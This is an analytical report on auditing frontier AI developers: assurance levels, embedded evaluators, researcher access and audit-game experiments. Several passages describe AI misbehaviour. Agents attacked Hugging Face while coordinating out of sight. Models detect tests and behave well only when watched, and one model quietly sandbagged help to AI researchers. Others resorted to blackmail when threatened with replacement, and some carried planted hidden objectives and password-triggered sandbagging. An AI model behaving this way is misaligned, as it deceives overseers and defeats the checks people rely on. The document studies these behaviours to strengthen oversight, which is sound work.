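At level 3 ("high assurance") the lead auditor stays for years. She has white-box access to every model, sees the training data, and may examine any system or decision. Her team follows training runs and releases as they happen, and an oversight body inspects the team's work. The auditors could state that the company had done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone who believes the company would cheat at any opportunity still shouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

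Level 4 ("very high assurance") is meant to satisfy even that person. Several teams with no ties to one another would each check the company, visit its buildings at short notice, take apart hardware samples to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could confirm whether the company had kept to an agreed restriction, even if it had tried hard to evade it. They could not rule out a new method of evasion or an undiscovered flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They estimate that level 3 or 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

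### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

Brundage and colleagues wrote that level 3 looked very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought that if serious investment began soon, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates.

The main difficulty is showing that nothing is missing. A level 2 auditor judges the evidence she receives, but a level 3 auditor also has to know that she has received all of it. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and its records account for 99.9% of their use. The missing 0.1% is equivalent to 100 chips running all the time. That is far too few to train a frontier model but plenty to strip the safety training from an existing one, which researchers have done with ten examples. Auditors can therefore use records of computing power to rule out a large secret project much more easily than a small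 one that could still be dangerous.

An auditor's findings can also become outdated within seconds, for example if an engineer switches off a filter. High assurance therefore requires equipment that monitors the system continuously and raises an alarm when something important changes. But the records needed to prove that nothing is missing often reveal how the company trains its models, so the company has a good reason to withhold them. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove facts about secret data without revealing it, but they are still too slow for models of this size. A trial of secure hardware with Anthropic and UK AISI used only small models that were not in commercial use.

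### From finished models to the companies that make them

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an API shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. However, the events of 2026 support the conclusion.

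One reason for these audits is that a model can do harm during internal use, long before its release. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face for several days in July 2026, coordinating on a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An evaluator with access only to release versions would never have seen it.

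Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures. Staff have to decide which agents to monitor, read the alarms and stop a test that goes wrong. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alarm and let the evaluation continue. An outsider could not have learned how the staff would respond by questioning the model.

Finally, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless to evaluators and behave differently in use. The ability seems to grow during training. Researchers found that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at one point in a training run and in over 20% at a later point.

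A little arithmetic shows how much this weakens a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a proportion m of ordinary tasks, recognises a proportion r of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The rate of misbehaviour in tests is then

m(1 − r).

If a model fails 1% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and none of those it does, an evaluator needs about 300 unrecognised tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the evaluator needs about 3,000 in total, and if it recognises all of them, no number of tests will reveal a failure.

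A model may also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's identity. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models were slightly more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

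An evaluator inside the company has some ways round this. She can read records of real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, and she can examine checkpoints from the middle of training, before the model has learned to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. In the example above, 300 records of real tasks would give her the same 95% chance if she could recognise misbehaviour in them. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling records of past behaviour does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

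### How an embedded assessment works

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. Other industries have long done this. In the United States, meat companies may not slaughter an animal for food unless a federal inspector is present, and at least two resident inspectors work at every nuclear power plant.

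In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out seven choices that a company and its evaluators have to make, and recommend a minimum for companies to adopt now.

| Choice | Main options | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any internal system or practice | How the company monitors its AI agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models are aligned |
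| How to gather evidence | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to investigate | When the company likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents and major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, before the work begins |
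| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where to take serious problems | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. To check this, evaluators would test checkpoints during training as well as the finished model, and look for training tasks that reward cheating. They would also ask whether the company's current methods will still work on the models it expects to have in a year.

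A fixed evaluation period is easier to plan and staff, so companies are more willing to agree to it. But the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something interesting, and their findings go out of date as the company changes its systems. Unannounced visits better show how the company normally works, but they are hard to arrange because the company has to vet the visitors and prepare their equipment. Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators who are always present, and would accept periodic visits only until that becomes possible.

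How much the public gains from an audit depends on what is published. A company could ask for a clause that lets it block publication. People would then learn only that a review had taken place, and many would assume it went well. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the final say over their reports. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the missing passages mattered to their conclusions.

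Companies may also worry that an evaluator's notes will end up in court. In 2020 an American judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest procedures for handling such orders, but admit that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because uncovering bad practice is part of an evaluation's purpose. A company that would rather not know about its flaws therefore has the same reason to refuse an evaluator as to skip a test. While assessments are voluntary, the companies that most need them may be especially likely to refuse.

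The recommended minimum is also narrow because it covers only what AI does inside the company, whereas much of the argument about expertise concerns how products affect their users. An evaluator who spent a year checking OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents might never learn that a crisis banner disappeared when a patient mentioned his blood tests. Charnock and colleagues call their list a starting point and want it to grow. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each company to host several organisations with expertise in different kinds of risk. Without something like this, embedded assessments would do little for doctors, teachers or speakers of Khmer.

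### The first two engagements

The research organisation METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own agents. The work was deep but covered very little of the company. It was about as long as a level 1 audit, but the evaluator could test internal systems that a level 1 auditor would know only from documents.

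The other engagement followed the attack on Hugging Face. In July and August, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why the agents had behaved as they did. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could ask more questions and fill gaps in the data. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board. This was too much for three people to read, so they spent about $400,000 on having AI agents do much of the analysis, though these were often unreliable.

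METR's evaluator at Anthropic found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, and Anthropic fixed one of them less than 24 hours after METR identified it. This is good evidence that even one outsider with the right access can find problems that a well-funded company has missed, and that a company will sometimes act on them quickly. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because it comes from three weeks at one company.

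The investigation at OpenAI had serious limits. The evaluators could read what the model had done, but they could not query it to test whether it would do the same again if one detail of the situation changed. They also lacked direct access to the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They studied only a short period, which Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) instead reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Both periods leave out the weeks before the June alarm, when an internal team had already seen signs of trouble. The public account of what OpenAI knew in those weeks comes mostly from OpenAI and from journalists.

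OpenAI could also remove almost any confidential information from the published report. The evaluators stated that, except where they had noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the evaluators on this, but a report by OpenAI alone would include no such assurance from outsiders who had seen the full text.

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

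### Turning access into evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up an objection to these arguments. A company can give evaluators badges and laptops and still leave them unable to establish anything. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people.

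The objection is right about access in general, but better-designed access would address much of it. At OpenAI, the evaluators had an enormous number of records but could not experiment on the model. They might have learned more about its motives from a smaller set of transcripts and a working copy of the model on OpenAI's servers. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods, write down the criteria for passing and failing before they start, and keep records good enough for another auditor to repeat the work. A company can meet all these conditions without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

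The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. If five developers each hosted two evaluators for each of the three areas in the recommended minimum, 30 people would have to work full time. Even that many may be hard to find. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether alignment methods will keep working takes expertise comparable to that of a senior alignment researcher, and the developers want to hire the same people. Chiodo would go further and require a counterpart on the audit team for every role in the development team. Organisations that place staff inside companies may also have to take them away from research and from testing models before release.

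Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to work on audits part-time, accrediting auditors, and pairing large professional-services firms with small specialist groups. These measures will take time. The researchers also warn against demanding more audits than qualified people can carry out, since that would encourage auditors to cut corners. AI can do some of the work, and will do it better as models improve, but somebody still has to check the results.

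More evaluators would not be enough if their methods didn't work. There is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that there are many questions about the state of the science. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to seek reward by cheating. The model was very willing to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment. Anthropic's researchers had every kind of access an auditor could ask for, and they knew how the model had been trained. An outside auditor who relied on the same tests would have passed the model.

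Good tests can also stop working once companies know about them. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) apply Goodhart's law to AI. Under this principle, people judged by a measure start to pursue the measure instead of what it stands for. For instance, a developer could train its model on the auditor's questions and improve the score without making the model safer. Brundage and colleagues would forbid companies from keeping the questions or training on them without the auditor's consent. They would also keep the aims of an audit fixed but let the methods change, because official standards usually take years to update and AI changes within months.

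### When a clean report misleads

An audit that finds nothing may reassure people more than it should. Suppose that 20% of developers have a serious hidden flaw, that an audit finds such a flaw with probability d, and that it never reports one that isn't there. The chance that a developer with a clean report has the flaw anyway is

0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8].

A clean report reduces the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 2% if the audit finds 90% of flaws, but only to about 18% if it finds 10%. The weaker audit still catches a tenth of the flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden. It does harm only when customers, insurers or officials see a clean report, treat an 18% risk as though it were 2%, and drop precautions they would otherwise have taken.

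Nobody knows d for a real audit of a frontier developer. One way to estimate it is to plant flaws in a test system and count how many the auditors find, much as Anthropic did with its reward-seeking model. Until someone does this regularly, the assurance levels are a rough substitute. A reader who knows that an audit was at level 1 can discount the result, because the auditors took the company's word for most things. This works only if the company states the level, scope and exclusions wherever it advertises the result.

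Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company updates the model or the software around it. They want each report to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and its safeguard settings, and to expire automatically when one of them changes. A company that updates its products every week would then need continuous auditing, or its reports would nearly always be expired.

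## The case for opening access to independent researchers

Independent researchers choose their own questions and aren't hired to reach a conclusion, whereas an auditor agrees with a company on what to examine and then gives a verdict. Longpre and Appel call these researchers third-party evaluators, as opposed to a company's own staff (first-party) and the people it contracts (second-party). A large group of them can study many different questions, including some that no company would put in an auditor's contract. But they don't promise to cover everything, so a company can't treat a lack of reported problems as evidence that its model is safe.

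### Which research needs which access

Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) introduced the idea of keeping a model on the developer's servers and controlling what each user can do with it. Approved researchers might study its internals if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild it. To find out what researchers needed, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023).

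Evaluation, which measures what models can do and how safely they behave, needed the least access. Five of the 15 evaluation papers used only an API, and interviewees thought that testers could still learn a lot by sending prompts and reading replies. None of the 19 alignment papers relied on an API alone, and almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning, because many methods for improving a model's behaviour work by training it further. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, needed the most access, since researchers have to read and alter activations and weights. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. The other seven papers were about robustness, a model's ability to withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs, and tended to use output probabilities and fine-tuning.

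About half of the 66 papers studied a model that the researchers or their employer had built. The share is probably lower across the field, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviews are more direct evidence of how restricted access affects outsiders. Seven researchers, all based mainly at universities, said that access often determined which projects they took on. Eight complained about missing information. In one published paper, the author had attributed a model's behaviour to a training method that the developer turned out not to have used.

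Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, and families of related models that differ in size or training. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat experiments. Only trusted researchers would get the most sensitive access, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified.

### What the companies offer

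The programmes of late 2026 fall well short of that. The table draws on OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and the two companies' announcements.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits | Up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for a year | Public models only |
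| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment | Usually $1,000 of API credits | Public models only, no fine-tuning |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anyone who can do the research, with or without a PhD | Four months of mentoring and about $15,000 a month for computing | Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's staff propose |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Researchers at selected institutions | Free use of OpenAI's advanced features | Meant for doing science with the model |

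The companies' staff decide which applicants to accept. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and Anthropic every month. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and does not explain rejections. OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy first, while Anthropic's description of its credits lists no conditions on publication. Fellows are supposed to produce something public, and Anthropic reports that over 65% have done so.

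Neither credit programme offers model internals, unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Anthropic lets only a few partners test its models before launch. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Gemini models among the closed models that customers could fine-tune in late 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

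The credits therefore make ordinary access cheaper but don't provide deeper access. They also buy too few replies to find rare failures reliably. If a long reply costs 10 cents, $1,000 buys 10,000 replies, which gives a researcher a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in about 3,300 replies. A developer is more likely to have overlooked failures rarer than that.

OpenAI's newest programme is much bigger and will eventually give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). A chemist who uses ChatGPT to plan experiments may notice a flaw in it, but the programme gives her no new way to study the model.

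An award of access doesn't guarantee that a researcher can start work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programmes and found that six did not state how long access lasts. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace for a university research team, but the university's policy required the IT department's permission to use it. Eighteen days after Lavinda asked for permission, the only response was an automated ticket.

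### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who does find something may not know whom to tell, or may fear losing her account if she admits how she found it. Longpre and colleagues made three proposals in 2025 to deal with this:

1. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard report. It would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the problem, name the policy it violates and state how often it happens.
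2. Developers would accept reports about every kind of flaw, where many had accepted only security bugs. They would also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules.
3. A shared Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, and publish it after a delay.

Suppose a pharmacist in Lisbon asks a chatbot about the dose of a child's medicine. In Portugal people write 2.5 as "2,5", and the chatbot tells her to give 25 millilitres instead of 2.5. She writes a short program that asks the question in 400 slightly different ways, and 12 of the answers are ten times too high. When she writes the number with a full stop, all 400 answers are right. The company's terms forbid automated data collection, so without a safe harbour she might stop at the first wrong answer and have only an anecdote to report.

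She sends the prompts, dates and error rate to the centre. Its staff try the prompts on other companies' models, find the same mistake in two of them, and alert all three developers and the maker of an app for parents that runs on one of the models. The first developer reproduces the error in an afternoon and retrains its model within two weeks. The app still uses an older version, so its maker asks for another month before the centre publishes the report. The pharmacist then runs her 400 questions again. If every answer is right, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is now below about 0.75%.

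Better reporting of this kind would make existing access more useful and would cost developers much less than building a secure interface to a model's internals.

The two companies' researcher programmes have adopted little of this. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) lists complaints including suspended accounts, too few ways to appeal and safe harbours too weak to remove the legal risk. OpenAI now tells suspended researchers how to appeal, but they still have to follow its usage policies. Anthropic can exempt researchers from its own policy, but only if they already work closely with one of its employees. It also runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks, which would not suit the pharmacist because a dosing error is not a jailbreak. Neither company's description of its programme mentions a standard flaw report or a shared centre.

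### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Researchers also use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so the people with the best models may get more done. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, gives five reasons why outsiders could fall behind. A company might never release its best model, or might use it internally for months first. The public version might refuse too many requests or cost too much. The company might also let only its employees fine-tune the model for their own work.

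If U(t) is the number of times faster that people can work with the best model at time t, and outsiders are a period d behind, insiders have an advantage of

U(t) / U(t − d).

If U doubles every six months, a three-month lag always makes insiders about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. If progress speeds up, the same lag gives insiders a growing advantage. The essay takes figures from a forecast in which the best model speeds up software research 2.8 times in June 2028 and 84 times in February 2029. Outsiders with a three-month lag would get speed-ups of roughly 2 and 9 times on those dates, so the insiders' advantage would grow from 1.4 times to more than 9. By the time outsiders had studied a model or invented a safeguard for it, the company might have moved on to a very different one.

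These numbers are speculative and, according to the essay, too high for outsiders, who often do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up programming. But the argument does not depend on the exact figures. One commenter adds that most safety researchers will probably be outside the leading company when their work matters most, since only one company can lead.

Signs of such a gap appeared in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), the model gave deliberately weakened help with frontier AI development, with no notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but much of that traffic was likely to come from AI researchers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, after an outcry, the company began openly transferring such requests to an older model.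 Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, argued that Anthropic should have given academics and non-profit researchers a version without these safeguards.

The essay's author did not expect safeguards to hold outsiders back much, because he or she had seen no complaints from safety researchers. Several then complained in the comments. One called cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for research on keeping untrustworthy models under control. A METR employee wrote that always working under Fable's safeguards would make it hard to measure how well AI does AI research, and another commenter reported that Apollo had no access to Fable without the safeguards. Companies relax safeguards for approved cybersecurity work, but nobody in the discussion knew of a similar scheme for AI research.

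AI companies could let outsiders use the best models as tools without letting them study the models' internals, or the reverse.

### Objections to opening access

Some applicants will have bad intentions. This hardly matters for credits, because a criminal can buy the same access, but it matters a great deal for a version without safeguards. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) recommends vetting researchers before they see sensitive components and limiting what they can do afterwards. A company can vet fifty people thoroughly but probably not thousands a week, so deep access would have to remain much rarer than credits.

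Developers may also worry about receiving many useless reports. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, only 5% of which describe real flaws, and an employee who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour reviewing each report. The company spends $50,000 to learn of 50 flaws, or $1,000 per flaw. Even if only one of the 1,000 reports described a real flaw, $50,000 could be a low price if that flaw were serious. A standard form would help by requiring senders to show how to reproduce the problem. It would help less against people who use AI to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

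Favouritism is harder to deal with, because a company that chooses its researchers can choose friendly ones, and a researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to embarrass it. Over 35% of Anthropic's former fellows went on to work there full-time. Fellows have still studied unwelcome subjects. In one project, they tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, such as blackmail, when threatened with replacement. But the fellows chose from projects that Anthropic's staff had proposed, so this is better evidence that the company tolerates bad news than that fellows can study whatever they like. An independent board of the kind Bucknall and Trager suggested would address favouritism in the choice of researchers, if companies agreed to be bound by its decisions.

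Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Some commenters on the access essay thought evaluators should keep quiet about any special access, partly so that other groups would not pester the companies for the same. Others objected that outsiders would struggle to press for better access if nobody knew who had it.

Companies can also withdraw access whenever they like. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was about to lose access to both companies' new models. By December the institute had nevertheless tested two of OpenAI's latest models with their safeguards off. An academic with a $1,000 grant has much less influence than a government institute, and she could lose a year's work if a company withdrew a model halfway through her project.

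Sometimes a company has little choice about withdrawing access to a model. On 12 June 2026, days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic complied by suspending the model for every customer. Researchers lost access too, although the suspension was temporary.

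### A legal right to data

In the European Union, researchers have a legal right to some data, so a company can't withdraw access at will. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to share data with vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections. A national regulator approves each researcher, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding and publish results free of charge.

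The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature had about 159 million, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI has to comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A vetted researcher might then be able to request records of how often ChatGPT's crisis banner appeared when users mentioned suicide. The clinicians who tested ChatGPT Health could only estimate this from cases they invented.

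But Article 40 covers data, and it gives researchers no right to access a model's weights, fine-tune the model or use a version without safeguards. Regulators can require a company to explain how its algorithms work, but researchers can't. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and OpenAI would probably argue that sharing its models' internals would do both. The designation also leaves out other developers' chatbots, unreleased models, and risks with no connection to the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation's scope to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the company.

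Even where the right applies, the company has a lot of control over how researchers get the data. *How to design data access for researchers* warns that platforms could use technical choices to limit research they can no longer refuse outright. The Open Data Institute describes a workshop at which one researcher showed that data from a platform's Article 40 catalogue left out information that any visitor to the platform could see.

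## Whether access to the weights helps outsiders find more

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only query a model cannot examine it rigorously. They made their case mostly by setting out which tests each kind of access allows. Critics of closed models rely heavily on this claim. Since then, several groups have deliberately hidden flaws in models and measured what helps people or AI agents find them, and their results are mixed.

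### Why deeper access should help

With access to the weights, searching for flaws takes much less computation. Suppose an auditor wants to know which tiny changes to an image would make a model misread it. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. If the auditor sees only the model's output scores, she can change each number slightly and query the model again, which takes 150,528 extra queries for one image. If she also has the weights, she can calculate the effects of all these changes together, with about as much computation as a few queries. There are more efficient methods that don't need the weights, but Casper and colleagues regard many of them as slower ways to find the same attack.

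White-box searches also find different failures. People looking for jailbreaks usually write sentences, whereas a search guided by gradients often produces gibberish that nobody would think to try. An auditor with white-box access can also alter the model's activations directly instead of searching for a prompt. If the model still behaves well, that is stronger evidence of safety than good behavior on a list of prompts, because the auditor did not have to guess the words that trigger a failure. But some of the altered activations may not correspond to any possible prompt, so a failure in this test may never happen in practice.

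When a model does badly on a dangerous task, it may lack the ability or may have it and not use it. Fine-tuning helps distinguish the two, because if a few training examples produce expert answers, the model probably had the ability already.

A model can pass a statistical test for discrimination and still rely on a biased association. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for this by strengthening or weakening a concept inside the model and measuring how much its decisions change. The method often showed substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed the risk, so outsiders could have found the bias by querying the model if they had known what to try.

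*Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) argues that deeper access also has drawbacks. A black-box test works on any model, whereas a white-box test has to suit the particular model and may stop working when the company changes it. Relying on information from the company also gives it more opportunities to cheat. For example, it could hand over a data sample that passes a fairness test and that the auditor can't tell from a genuine one. Le Merrer and Tredan think black-box audits can be manipulated too. They want auditors to assume as little as possible about the model and to have legal means of checking whatever the company tells them. The worry about cheating applies more to records than to weights, because an auditor can run the weights herself and compare the answers with the public product's.

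### A contest decided by training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.) describes the best-known experiment on this question, an auditing game that Anthropic ran. One group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim, and four other teams tried to discover it.

The aim was to please reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the preferences. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned to please reward models in general. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

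| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the aim | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found the aim | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but only queried the model | Found the aim | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Failed | More than 70 |

This result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because no team had the weights without the training data. All three winning teams succeeded by finding the fictional documents, which made up about one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the main training sample. Team 3 found them without looking inside the model, by searching the data for a fictional person's name. That search worked only because of an accident in how the researchers had written the documents, but the team's queries had also led the model to mention reward models, and searching for that phrase would have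 worked too. Team 4, which lost, used the model in much the same way as Team 3 but didn't have the data.

Team 1's quick success is also weaker evidence for internals than it seems. Its only active member used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can try to interpret. That member entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours and noticed a feature connected with reward models' preferences. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the training texts that activate it most, so examining this feature led straight to the fictional documents. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into an ordinary search by meaning, which didn't use Claude, and one of the documents ranked twentieth. The autoencoder did work in some cases where the search failed, such as when the auditor started from a conversation in which the model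 recommended chocolate.

Team 4 was also at a disadvantage because its members came from outside Anthropic and had one less day for the second part of the game. They could have learned all 52 preferences by asking the model about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them, but nobody on the team knew about the study.

A later experiment tested whether access to a model's internals helps an auditor who doesn't have the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. An AI auditor investigating a deliberately misaligned model succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials without the tool and in 12% to 15% with it.

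Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with the secret aim from Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data. Marks and colleagues had found two black-box tricks that exposed the secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of responses. After the new model was trained to resist questioning, it almost never revealed the secret under either trick. One feature became active both when the model exploited the preferences and when it read the fictional documents. But in the original Llama this feature responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry, so an auditor might not have understood what it meant. The researchers did not run another auditing game to test this.

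### Models that underperform on purpose

An evaluator who tests for dangerous abilities needs to know whether a model is sandbagging, or doing worse than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models and another had to identify which were sandbagging.

Two of the five models hid some of their abilities. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces rather than two. The other three models were harmless, but the first team had given two of them suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

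In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could query the models and read their activations, but they classified only one of the five correctly. They recommended Cedar as the only model fit to release, and thought each of the harmless models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging.

The auditors' mistakes came mostly from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They also had probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, but they also flagged double negatives. The auditors could not tell which flags were correct, so they gave them little weight. They would have done somewhat better if they had trusted the probes more.

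In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on one worked example improved its scores sharply, and the auditors raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one harmless model. They wrongly became less suspicious of Oak too, because they ran out of time to train it on a hacking exercise. They finished with two correct answers out of five, when tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average.

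The training itself worked much better than this score suggests. When the researchers later trained each sandbagging model on one correct answer from the test it was failing, they restored its full ability every time. But the same training also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This is a serious problem for an evaluator trying to establish that someone deceived her. It matters less if she wants to know how much a model could help an attacker, because she can use the score after training whether or not the model was sandbagging.

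This success may not carry over to other cases. The models underperformed because people had trained them to, and it might be harder to get full performance from a model that developed the tendency by itself. The tests also had clear right answers, which many real tasks lack. Still, AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. Probes need access to the model's activations, while training needs only a way to fine-tune the model, which developers have at times sold to ordinary customers.

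### Where better prompts won

The strongest evidence against the need for internals comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained in each behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. These combinations gave them 56 models.

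An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing as the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
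| Chat and choosing how replies begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three methods, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best sets of tools were all black-box. In text completion, the model continues a plain document instead of answering a user. It can also write the user's next message or continue a reply that the auditor has started. These methods helped only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. On its own, the agent often didn't use them or used them badly.

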